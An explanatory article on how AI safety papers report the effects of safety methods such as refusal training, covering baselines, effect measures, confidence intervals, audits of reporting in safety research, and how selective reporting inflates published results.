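# How AI safety papers report the effects of safety methods: selective reporting, missing baselines and evidence synthesis

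## What a reported safety result consists of

Much AI safety research develops methods for making AI systems less likely to do harm. Many of these methods apply to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer requests in writing. Developers may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, place a filter in front of it, steer it by changing its internal activity while it runs, or try to make it forget hazardous knowledge (unlearning). A paper on such a method usually reports the improvement as a number, such as the percentage by which harmful answers fell on a set of test requests. People rely on these numbers to choose between methods, so their choices depend partly on how authors produce the numbers and what they leave out.

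Questions of this kind belong to meta-research, which Ioannidis (2018), in *Meta-research*, defined as the study of research itself: its methods, reporting, reproducibility, evaluation and incentives. Ioannidis, Fanelli and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-research*, placed a single meta-analysis, which pools the studies of one question, outside the field's primary remit, but included work that looks across many meta-analyses to see how common a bias is. Meta-research would therefore cover how often papers on refusal training omit their worst benchmark. Whether refusal training works is a question for safety research, but in practice it is hard to answer without some idea of how often such results are omitted. Medical researchers have studied both kinds of question for much longer than AI safety researchers have, and all the empirical figures in this section come from medicine unless otherwise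 stated.

### The parts of a result

In a hypothetical paper with invented numbers, researchers give a language model refusal training, which is further training on examples of declining harmful requests. On benchmark A, a fixed set of 500 harmful prompts, the model complies with 20% of the prompts before the training and 8% after it. On benchmark B, a second set of harmful prompts, compliance falls from 12% to 11%. Wrongful refusals, where the model turns down a harmless request, rise from 5% to 14%. The researchers also test the original model on A with a one-line safety instruction in front of each prompt, and it complies with 9% of them. The abstract reads "60% fewer harmful answers".

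An intervention is a method applied to an AI system to make it safer, in this case refusal training. An outcome is a quantity that the authors measure to judge the intervention, and the paper has two, harmful compliance and wrongful refusal. A baseline is whatever the authors compare the treated model with, and an effect is the difference in an outcome between the treated model and a stated baseline. Refusal training has an effect on A of 12 percentage points against the original model and 1 point against the one-line instruction, so "the effect of refusal training" is ambiguous unless the baseline is stated.

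Each part needs a detailed description. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current checklist for reports of randomised medical trials, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask authors to describe the intervention and the comparator in enough detail for others to repeat them. For every outcome, they also ask for the exact variable, how it is aggregated and the time point. For a language model, the equivalent details would include the model's version and settings, and whether the researchers drew one answer per prompt or counted the worst of several.

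The result also depends on a judge that decides which answers count as harmful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as an often highly imperfect stand-in for the criterion that researchers care about. It also distinguishes the estimate from the estimand, the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. In the invented paper, 8% is an estimate. The estimand might be the probability that this model, under these settings, complies with a harmful request drawn from a wider population that the authors would have to specify.

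Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims, which are progressively stronger and can all rest on the same pair of numbers. The descriptive claim is that the judge flagged 40 answers instead of 100, which the counts establish. The inferential claim is that the trained model would also comply less often with other prompts of the same kind. The evaluative claim is that the trained model is safer, which also requires that compliance on such prompts be a reasonable measure of safety. They compare this to a drug with better three-year survival than the standard treatment, whose side effects and cost must be considered before anyone calls it superior.

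The last part of a reported result is its uncertainty. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, say that every estimate should come with a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval. An effect record is one structured entry that combines all the parts and notes where in the paper the values appear. The invented paper yields four effect records.

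| Outcome and baseline | Baseline | Refusal training | Absolute difference | Relative change | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance on A, untreated model | 20% | 8% | −12 points | −60% | 0.35 |
| Harmful compliance on B, untreated model | 12% | 11% | −1 point | −8% | 0.91 |
| Wrongful refusals, untreated model | 5% | 14% | +9 points | +180% | 3.09 |
| Harmful compliance on A, one-line instruction | 9% | 8% | −1 point | −11% | 0.88 |

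### What each baseline is for

The US Food and Drug Administration's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) explains that a drug trial uses a control group to separate what the treatment caused from what would have happened anyway. The control group can receive a placebo, no treatment, a different dose, or a different active treatment. Baselines in AI safety papers include close counterparts to these four options.

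The untreated baseline is the same model, measured in the same way, without the intervention. A safety result needs at least this comparison to show whether the intervention changed anything, and the baseline has to come from the same experiment. If the figure is copied from another paper that used a different judge and settings, those differences could explain some or all of the apparent effect. The FDA has a similar concern about using patients from earlier studies as controls, and accepts them only in the unusual cases where the course of the disease is predictable.

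A simple baseline is an easier alternative to the intervention, measured on the same outcome. In this example, it is the one-line instruction. Comparing the two helps show whether the intervention is worth the effort and risk. Training requires data and computing time and may damage the model, while an instruction takes a minute to write. An intervention can pass the first comparison easily and still fail this one, as the one in the invented paper more or less does.

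A comparison with the strongest earlier method helps developers who have already decided to use a safety method choose which one, but the comparison has to be fair. For comparisons of two treatments, the FDA lists dose, patient population, and the choice and timing of endpoints as the points that have to be fair. Tuning the new method for weeks while running the old one on its default settings is like comparing two drugs at unfair doses, because the tuning could account for the difference in results.

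The random or placebo control is the least obvious of the four. It is an intervention of the same size and kind as the method but without the supposed active ingredient, such as steering along a random direction instead of the "refusal" direction, or doing the same amount of training on unrelated text. It shows whether the effect comes from the method's specific content or whether any disturbance of that size would have produced it. The invented paper lacks this control, but some arithmetic can stand in for it. Suppose the original model refused an extra share of all requests at random, just enough to raise wrongful refusals from 5% to 14%. That share is about 9.5% of the requests it used to answer, so harmful compliance on A would fall from 20% to about 18%. Random refusal would therefore account for about 2 of the 12 points. The training does seem to have taught the model to tell harmful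 prompts on A from harmless ones, which counts in its favour and which neither the abstract nor the other baselines would show.

Each of these baselines provides information that the others do not. If the authors had measured only refusal training (8%) and the instruction (9%), a reader could not tell whether both work or neither does. Similarly, the FDA says that finding a new drug no worse than an old one is evidence of the new drug's effectiveness only if the trial could have distinguished an effective treatment from an ineffective one. The untreated model's 20% is high enough for a reduction to be measurable on benchmark A.

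### One experiment, several correct numbers

For an outcome with two possible values, such as complied or refused, Higgins and colleagues define the common effect measures from the proportions in the two groups, or arms. Write $p_0$ for the baseline proportion and $p_1$ for the treated one. The absolute difference (risk difference, in medicine) is $p_0 - p_1$, which on A is 20 − 8 = 12 points. The risk ratio is $p_1/p_0$, or 0.4, and the relative reduction is one minus that, 60%. The odds ratio compares odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event:

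$$\frac{0.08/0.92}{0.20/0.80} \approx 0.35$$

All of these figures are correct, but they leave different impressions. "12 points" means that out of every 100 prompts like those on A, the trained model gives harmful answers to 12 fewer. "60% fewer" sounds like the removal of most of a problem, but it also describes a fall in compliance from 1% to 0.4%. Similarly, Higgins and colleagues note that a risk ratio of 0.75 fits both a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 4% to 3%. A reader who mistakes the odds ratio of 0.35 for a risk ratio will think the reduction was 65%. Higgins and colleagues describe this misreading, which always overstates the effect, as quite common in published medical reports.

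The relative change also depends on whether the paper counts safe or unsafe answers. Safe answers on A rise from 80% to 92%, so the paper could have reported "15% more safe answers" instead of a 60% drop in unsafe ones. The absolute difference is 12 points either way, and the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal (about 2.9).

Then there is the gain over the simple baseline, 45 harmful answers against 40. With 500 prompts in each arm, the 95% interval around that 1-point difference is

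$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{500} + \frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{500}} \approx \pm 3.5 \text{ points}$$

The training might be 4.5 points better than the instruction or 2.5 points worse. The 12-point effect has an interval of about ±4.2 points, which excludes zero. The formula treats the arms as independent. If both models answered the same 500 prompts, comparing their answers prompt by prompt would normally narrow the interval, but not enough to matter here. Even in the most favourable case, where the result changed on only five prompts and improved on all five, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06. It would take roughly 6,000 prompts per arm for the interval around a 1-point gap at these rates to exclude zero. Drawing ten answers to each prompt would not substitute for more prompts, because answers to the same prompt are not independent observations; Higgins and colleagues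 warn of the same error with repeated measurements on one patient. The interval also covers only the variation from sampling prompts, and a second training run of the same method could give a different result.

Higgins and colleagues prefer counts to percentages because a rounded percentage can match more than one count. With 500 prompts, "8%" could mean 38 to 42 harmful answers and "9%" could mean 43 to 47, so a reader with only the percentages cannot tell whether the two results differ by one answer or by nine.

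The remaining two rows of the table disagree with the first. The trial-reporting guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* states that relative effects usually carry over better than absolute ones from one baseline risk to another, which is a good reason to report them. But a 60% reduction applied to B would predict 4.8%, and the authors measured 11%. Perhaps the training examples resembled A. No choice of effect measure removes the disagreement between the benchmarks, and averaging the two would hide it.

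Higgins and colleagues recommend absolute numbers for weighing benefits against harms, and the harm here is wrongful refusals. As an illustration, if one request in a hundred were harmful and the rates from benchmark A and the harmless test requests carried over to real use, the training would prevent 12 harmful answers and add 891 wrongful refusals in 10,000 requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the 12 answers would have been, and for some kinds of harm it plainly is. The relative figure, "60% fewer", is not enough to judge this. The example also has no figure for wrongful refusals under the one-line instruction, so a developer can't make the comparison they would most want, between the training and the instruction.

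Medical studies show that the way a treatment's effect is expressed can affect whether people accept it. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) asked 2,978 people to imagine a 6% ten-year risk of heart disease and a daily pill that would lower it by 30% in relative terms. The pill was chosen by 74% of those who saw the relative figure, compared with 51% to 56% of those who saw the same effect in each of five absolute formats. The decision was hypothetical and the volunteers were unusually well educated, but doctors seem to react in the same way. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, 68% of general practitioners accepted a drug described as halving a risk of cardiovascular death, while 18% accepted it when the same effect was described as raising the chance of avoiding that death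 from 98% to 99%. None of these works includes a comparable experiment on readers of safety papers, though there is no obvious reason they would react differently.

Hopewell and colleagues ask for both the absolute and the relative effect of any two-valued outcome. Reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trial authors report both, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. According to *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, the rate in each arm plus one effect measure arguably conveys the full picture. This lighter requirement seems better for safety papers, since anyone can compute the other measures from the two rates.

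### From the experiment to the policy document

The first distortions arise in the experiment, before anything is reported. In the invented example, if the authors never run the one-line instruction, no reader can recover the 9% figure. A judge that misclassifies evasive answers as compliance, or the reverse, changes every number calculated from its labels.

Authors may report one result and omit another, or report only the best of five training runs. This is called selective reporting, which means publishing only some outcomes, analyses or runs, chosen by how they turned out. Publication bias occurs when a whole study goes unpublished because its results were disappointing. Both make published effects larger, on average, than the true ones.

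An abstract can reduce a full and honest table to one figure. "60% fewer harmful answers" is true of benchmark A, but it omits benchmark B, the wrongful refusals, the simple baseline, the interval and the 20% starting rate. Lack of space is a poor excuse, since a fuller summary fits in two lines: "harmful compliance fell from 20% to 8% on A and from 12% to 11% on B; a one-line instruction reached 9% on A; wrongful refusals rose from 5% to 14%".

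A survey of the field may omit the effect altogether. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, screened 2,783 papers on AI safety by title and abstract, read those that passed in full, and kept 383. They coded each paper's keywords, its type of method and the risks it addresses, but don't mention coding effect sizes or baselines. That suits their purpose, which was to map what the field works on, but readers would be misled if they assumed that the methods included had been shown to work.

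A survey meant to establish which safety methods work would need other steps. Extraction turns each paper's results into effect records. Synthesis draws a conclusion from the records of several papers, by pooling them or by another stated rule. Reviewers would also assess risk of bias, making a structured judgement of how far a study's design or reporting may have shifted its result. If doubt remained, someone could attempt a replication, repeating the experiment from the released code or the published description.

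By the time the figure reaches a policy document, it may read "refusal training reduces harm by 60%". The claim is now about a technique in general rather than one model on one set of 500 prompts, and about harm in the world rather than answers that a judge flagged. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, a descriptive claim has become an evaluative one without any new evidence. This last step is also documented in public health. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* contrasts the statement that mammography cuts the risk of dying of breast cancer by 25% with the same data as a frequency, one fewer death per 1,000 women. An official who sees only the 25%, or only the 60%, can't calculate the absolute reduction, because the baseline rate was omitted two documents earlier.

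## Audits of what safety papers report and leave out

The invented paper on refusal training tested a one-line instruction and left the result out of its abstract. Researchers measure how often real papers leave things out by auditing a set of papers and recording whether each one reports certain items. The audit that measures this most directly for AI safety is a pilot of ten papers by a single researcher. Much larger audits cover machine learning in general, or only one aspect of safety research, such as whether the code runs.

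### How an audit works

An audit starts from a sampling frame, the list of papers it can draw from. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They searched OpenAlex, a large index of academic work, for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT", got 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 that met their criteria. To estimate what the search had missed, they checked 9,379 records on related topics that it had not returned, and found that 336 qualified. This implies that the search missed about 4,800 papers and that the frame captured roughly 60% of the relevant work on those topics.

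An audit of safety papers must also define "safety paper", and the definition changes the sample a lot. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and counted research as safety only if it concerned highly capable systems (misalignment, misuse, loss of control, catastrophic risk). Of 1,882 papers that an earlier classification had labelled as safety under a broader definition, they labelled only 27% as safety. Neither definition is wrong, but a rate measured under one may not hold under the other.

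The codebook contains the questions and the rules for what counts as a yes, which materials a coder may consult, and what to do in doubtful cases. If coders must choose the lower score when unsure, as in the ten-paper pilot's companion audit, good practice will look somewhat rarer than it is.

In double coding, two people code the same papers independently, which shows which questions depend on the reader's judgement. For *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, a second coder re-coded ten systems. The two coders agreed on 90% of codes for whether the developers had released their materials, but on only 50% to 65% for more interpretive questions, including what the developers disclosed about selection. The second coder had read only the abstracts, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information rather than vague questions.

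Raw agreement can mislead, because coders who give the same answer almost every time will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items the coders agree on, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder uses each answer. Suppose two coders agree on 88 of 100 papers. If each answers yes for half the papers, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.76. If each answers yes for 90 papers, $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.33, even though the coders still agree on 88 papers.

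Kappa can be low even when two coders nearly always agree, if almost all their answers are the same. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had two testers rate the installation guides of safety benchmarks. Both testers answered yes for 22 guides and the other two were borderline, but kappa was only 0.47. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided answers, was 0.90. So it makes sense to look at kappa and raw agreement together. Neither shows that the coders are right, since two people who follow the same flawed rule can agree perfectly.

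### Ten alignment papers

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, registered a plan in a public archive to draw a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four areas and have two people code them. So far he has published a first instalment covering ten papers, which he coded alone. Four are about training models on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and three are about red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) and other safety evaluation. Two are about interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and one is about robustness.

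| Item | Papers with the item | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 40% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| Stated limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |

Navaie treats the zero as the strongest result. None of the ten papers cites an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. But zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate well above zero. The interval formula in the previous section is no help here, because at an observed share of 0% it has no width at all, which would mean that ten papers had settled the matter. Navaie uses the Wilson interval, which keeps every true rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors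 of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself. For an observed share of zero, the condition is

$$p \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \le \frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{13.84} \approx 27.8\%$$

If one alignment paper in ten had independent verification, a random sample of ten papers would include none of them 35% of the time. If the true rate were 27.8%, the chance would still be about 4%.

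From this upper bound, Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research, even if the coding missed some cases. That seems too strong. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and he doesn't explain how he chose these ten papers from the planned sample. It also doesn't account for coding mistakes. If a single coder recognised only seven in ten genuine cases, the upper bound would rise to about 40%, and without a second coder there is no way to estimate how many he missed.

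The item itself is also flawed. Replications nearly always come after the original paper, so the original can't cite them. An outside audit or red-team exercise can happen before publication, so its absence from all ten papers is informative. But the 0% figure covers only verification before publication, and the share of safety claims that someone eventually checks could be quite different.

The 40% for worst-case results is even less informative about the field, because it is just the share of red-teaming and robustness papers in the sample. All four of those papers had such results, and none of the six papers on RLHF and interpretability did, so a different mix of papers would have produced a different figure. The difference between areas is more interesting, if it also appears in a larger sample. The 90% for limitations is the share of papers with a substantive limitations section that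 goes beyond boilerplate, which Navaie calls a deliberately low bar.

Navaie described the full study as in progress, and it does not seem to have appeared as of early October 2026. It would help a good deal, but even a result of zero out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 11%.

### Eight influential papers

In the same paper, Navaie proposes a rubric for conferences, funders and laboratories, and uses it to score eight well-known works from 2017 to 2023, including the InstructGPT and Constitutional AI papers and the GPT-4 technical report. The rubric has eight principles, and a paper gets 0 on a principle if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if it meets a stated threshold. The last four columns show the average scores.

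| Principle | Threshold for a 2 | RLHF (4 papers) | Red-teaming (2) | Interpretability (1) | Robustness (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code, data and evaluation material for real scrutiny, or a documented plan for restricted items | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full reporting | Failures and null results alongside successes; disclosure of funding, conflicts and special access; a channel for corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
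| Proportionate claims | Clear metrics and baselines that fit the claims, enough detail, at least one robustness check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent verification | Replication by another team, structured outside red-teaming, or a release built for hostile checks | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Care of materials | Versioned release with a stable identifier, software environment, licence and maintainer | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
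| Red-teaming | Explicit threat model, systematic tests, successes and failures | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | Structured list of assumptions and failure modes, remaining risk, sensitivity or calibration analysis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision relevance | Limits of the claim, disclosure of interests, guidance on when to rely on it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full reporting scored 0 in every group, but a reader can't conclude from this that all eight teams withheld failures. The principle has three parts, and the codebook has no rule for combining them into one score. On the part about selective reporting, a paper earns a 1 just for noting some limitations. Nine of the ten pilot papers had a substantive limitations section, so it would be surprising if none of these eight papers did. The lowest-scoring part may decide the overall score, in which case a paper with complete results but no mechanism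 for corrections would also get 0.

Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the group averages are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. Under the codebook, a 1 means strong internal checks without any outside ones, and given these averages, at most one of the eight papers could have scored a 2. His underlying point that outside verification was rare in these papers therefore still holds.

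A second coder scored three of the eight papers on eight principles, which gives 24 cells. The coders agreed on 20 of them (83%), and the weighted kappa was 0.79. The weighting counts a one-step disagreement (0 against 1) a quarter as much as a two-step disagreement. A kappa of 0.79 would normally count as substantial agreement, but all 24 cells come from three papers, so the uncertainty around it is wide, as Navaie acknowledges.

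Pooling all eight principles raises another doubt, because four of them have the same average in every group. If both coders learned that "full reporting" is always 0 and "decision relevance" is always 1, they would agree on those cells, and the pooled kappa would count this as agreement beyond chance even though the rubric had not separated a better paper from a worse one. A separate kappa for each principle would address this but would require many more than three papers.

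Navaie picked the eight papers for breadth, so an interval around their scores would not describe alignment research as a whole. He presents the exercise as a test of whether people can apply the rubric, and it is adequate for that purpose.

### Larger audits, mostly of other things

The best count of baselines is old and comes from general machine learning. In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) examined 121 papers on supervised learning (programs that learn to predict from labelled examples) from the 2017 volume of a leading conference, now called NeurIPS. Two reviewers answered a one-page question sheet for each paper, and a third did the same if they disagreed. In 91% of the papers, the authors reported no uninformed baseline, meaning the score a method would get by guessing. Only 55% included a comparison with a state-of-the-art method. Confidence intervals appeared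 in 32% of the papers, never with an explanation of how they were calculated, and 3% contained a formal comparison between methods.

Király and colleagues argue that authors can't claim to beat guesswork without the first baseline, or to beat existing methods without the second. The 91% is probably less damaging than it sounds, because a method that matches a strong competitor on a familiar task often beats guessing by an obvious margin. It is riskier to assume this for safety interventions. In the invented example, random refusal would have produced 2 of the 12 points, and the share could be much larger for a weaker method.

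None of the audits in this section counts how often papers on safety methods include an untreated baseline or a simple one. Navaie's rubric comes closest, but it groups baselines with metrics, experimental detail and robustness checks under one principle, so readers can't work out a figure for baselines alone. That figure is arguably the most useful one a future audit could supply, and it would be fairly easy to collect.

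More is known about how papers report uncertainty, though again not for safety papers specifically. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to study construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, they selected the 445 from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If the rate is similar for safety papers, readers of most of them have to work out for themselves whether a small advantage could be noise. Bean and colleagues also found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using test items that were easy to obtain. A narrow confidence interval on such a benchmark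 is weak evidence about performance on other kinds of requests.

Chu and colleagues audited all 31 safety benchmarks they could find from November 2022 to November 2024 on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals), prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) and hallucination (invented facts). Two doctoral researchers tried to run the code, with a limit of four hours of setup and debugging per benchmark, and Chu and colleagues kept the more favourable of the two outcomes. The work took over 220 hours. They report that 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, 16% had flawless installation guides and 6% had appropriate ethical guidance in the repository.

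The 39% depends on the choice of denominator. Chu and colleagues state that the other 61% of repositories need modifications before they run, but their own percentages imply that, of the 31 benchmarks, 12 ran as supplied, 9 ran after fixes, 3 never ran, and 7 had no public code. Half of the 24 benchmarks with code therefore ran as supplied. The nine that needed fixes are the main concern when comparing safety results, because if each team repairs the same benchmark in its own way, two papers can report scores on it that come from different code. A typical cause is a software library update that breaks scripts written for an earlier, unrecorded version. The audit shows that such differences in code can arise, but not how much they change the scores.

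They also looked for official public code for 382 other papers on the same three topics and found it for 44%, compared with 87% of the benchmark papers. The 382 came from curated reading lists of well-known work, so the rate for obscure papers may well be lower.

A safety result is also specific to a model version and its settings, which authors often leave out. Gringras and Salahshoor examined the full text of 4,757 papers and found that 18.4% stated an evaluation date. Of 524 papers on models that can reason at length before they answer, 21.2% disclosed whether the authors had switched reasoning on. In abstracts the figure was 2.2%. These papers measure what models can do in applied fields, and most are not about safety interventions. The rates also depend on which papers are sampled. An earlier audit of 159 medical papers in top-ranked journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found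 that 50.9% gave the date of the queries.

Gringras and Salahshoor's main finding is that the median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers give no evaluation date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume one, normally 180 days before publication. For the 746 scored papers with a stated date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who state dates may also choose newer models, so this smaller figure may not apply to the other papers. The existence of a gap is therefore much more certain than its size.

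The largest audit of safety papers is by Silva and Oduro. They mainly ask whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities (none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions them in its title or abstract), and as part of this they recorded the kind of evidence each paper uses. They found automated metrics in 93.8% of the safety papers, compared with 68.5% of papers on AI ethics. Of the safety papers, 1.1% use human studies, 0.8% use data from deployed systems and 0.4% use audits of systems. If these figures are about right, almost everything known about safety interventions in this literature comes from scores computed on model outputs, and very little from observing what happens to users.

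The exact percentages may be unreliable because a language model coded the papers from titles and abstracts only, so human studies described only in the body of a paper aren't counted. Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat part of the work, and one author settled the disagreements. They report agreement for labels such as "mentions social harm" (85%, kappa 0.70), but not for the evidence types. The comparison with ethics papers is somewhat more reliable than the percentages themselves, since the same model coded both groups in the same way. The coding method is unlikely to explain all of the tenfold difference in human studies.

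### Omission and distortion

An audit entry of "no simple baseline" does not show whether the authors never ran one or ran one and left it out. Suppose the paper reports that refusal training cut a model's compliance with harmful prompts from 20% to 8%. The authors may never have tried telling the model in the prompt to refuse. They may have tried it, found that compliance fell to 9%, and left out the result because it made the training look pointless. Or compliance may have fallen only to 19%, and they cut the result for space. The training's advantage over the instruction would be 1 percentage point in the second case and 11 in the third.

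An audit can show that a good practice is rare, which is a reason to trust individual results less, but not what the missing results would have been or how far published effects are from the true ones. Gringras and Salahshoor make the same point about outdated models, since how far a model is behind the frontier doesn't tell us how wrong the findings about it are. Measuring the distortion requires running the missing baseline or replicating the whole study.

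The presence of an item is not much safer to interpret than its absence. Király and colleagues deliberately recorded only whether each step of the argument was there, not whether it was done properly, so a paper with a badly tuned competing method and a wrongly calculated interval would have passed.

### Checklists, and how authors might game them

These audits tend to end with a checklist. Bean and colleagues provide one for people who build benchmarks, and Chu and colleagues provide one for benchmark code and documentation. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI v1.2, a 13-item reporting standard for papers that test an existing language model on some task. Authors following it would report what they tested, including the exact model version, the date, the reasoning mode, access to tools, the software around the model, the prompting strategy and the sampling settings. Gringras and Salahshoor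 intend the existing reporting standards for medical AI to add the items they lack, and VERSIO-AI to be used for papers that no other standard covers. It is still a candidate specification, open to public comment. Its items would provide much of the information needed for the "model" part of an effect record, which now often has to be guessed.

Navaie adds seven safeguards to his rubric to address the usual objection to checklists, which is that authors learn to fill them in without doing what they ask for. Once a conference rewards an uncertainty section, every paper will have one, and many will be empty. Two of the safeguards matter most. Conferences and funders would pick accepted papers at random and check whether the promised code and data exist and match the description. A fixed fraction of high-stakes claims, chosen by lottery, would also go to an outside team for replication or a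 hostile test. The remaining safeguards mostly make tampering and secrecy visible, for example through published file fingerprints that reveal later changes and a public log of anything the authors withhold.

Random checks raise the expected penalty for faking compliance, but if few claims are checked, the penalty for being caught must be large. If a conference checks 5% of claims and catches every faked one it checks, an author who saves a month of work by faking loses on average only if being caught sets them back more than twenty months. A retraction might do that, but a note on a public issue tracker probably wouldn't. Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for adversarial verification, which would pay for some of the checks.

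The lottery also has a gap because it covers only the upper two of four tiers, which are claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures and claims that people use to justify deployment or policy. Laboratories could therefore avoid verification by labelling their strongest claims as lower-tier, although Navaie argues that the lottery prevents this. It can do so only if someone other than the authors assigns the tier, and the proposal doesn't name anyone to do that.

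Navaie does not claim to have eliminated gaming, and he calls the rubric a proposal that still needs validation. No one yet knows whether papers with higher scores are more reliable. He suggests matching papers that follow these practices with papers that don't, then comparing how often each group's results replicate and how often later work corrects them.

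## How selective reporting inflates results and how it is detected

Safety papers seem to leave a lot out, with complete reporting in only one of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot. Omitting a benchmark biases the remaining results upward if the team dropped it because the method did badly on it, but not if they dropped it because the evaluation code broke. The size of the bias depends mostly on how many results the team could choose from and how much those results vary.

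### What authors can choose

In the invented paper on refusal training, the authors could have improved their headline figure in several ways without falsifying any numbers. Some selection also happens outside the paper. Suppose five teams try similar refusal training, four see no improvement and don't publish, and the fifth publishes. Readers can't detect this publication bias from the fifth team's paper, and that team may not know about the other four.

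Within a paper, authors can leave out an outcome, for example by reporting how often a model complies with harmful requests but not how often it wrongly refuses harmless ones. They can also report only some of the benchmarks or training runs. A reader who knows the field may notice a missing standard benchmark but not a missing training run. Teams often train a model several times with different seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training) and save several checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training). Scores vary somewhat across seeds and checkpoints, and the paper may report only the best.

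Unequal tuning is a less obvious form of selection. If researchers try 20 settings for their own method and run a rival method once with its default settings, they are comparing the best of 20 results with a single one.

Authors can also decide how to analyse the outputs after seeing them, for instance which prompts to exclude as ambiguous or whether a half-refusal counts as safe. When the aim is a p-value below 0.05, researchers call this p-hacking. It can happen without bad faith, because people who get a disappointing result tend to look for a bug in the evaluation code and may not look as hard after a pleasing one.

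Safety evaluators also choose how many attempts to count. *EvalSafetyGap* illustrates this with a hypothetical model that gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Both figures are accurate, so a paper proposing a defence could report 1% and a paper proposing an attack could report 63%. The survey therefore recommends that evaluators fix the numbers of attempts in advance and report the result for each number.

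### The arithmetic of picking the best

Suppose a method does nothing, and its authors test it on $k$ independent benchmarks, counting a difference as real if its p-value is below 0.05. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so all $k$ find nothing with probability $0.95^k$. The chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 40% for ten benchmarks. In a two-sided test, half of the false positives make the method look harmful. The chance of at least one that makes it look good is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%.

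Authors who don't use significance tests can still pick the largest improvement, so it also helps to know how large the best of $k$ null results will be on average. Measure each result in standard errors and assume that it follows a normal distribution around zero. The best of the $k$ results equals $x$ when one of them is $x$ and the other $k-1$ are lower. Averaging over all values of $x$ gives

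$$E[\text{best of } k] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a result below $x$. For $k = 10$ the answer is 1.54 standard errors. The 12-point effect in the invented paper has a standard error of about 2 points, so with similar noise the best of ten useless results would look like an improvement of about 3 points.

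| Results to choose from | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected best, in standard errors | Expected best in points, independent results | Expected best in points, one shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.25 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The points assume a standard error of 2, and the second and third columns assume independent results.

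An extra 3 points from selective reporting would matter little if the real effect were 12 points, but it is three times the training's 1-point advantage over the one-line instruction. Selective reporting is therefore most misleading in comparisons with a simple baseline or a strong rival, where the real differences are often small.

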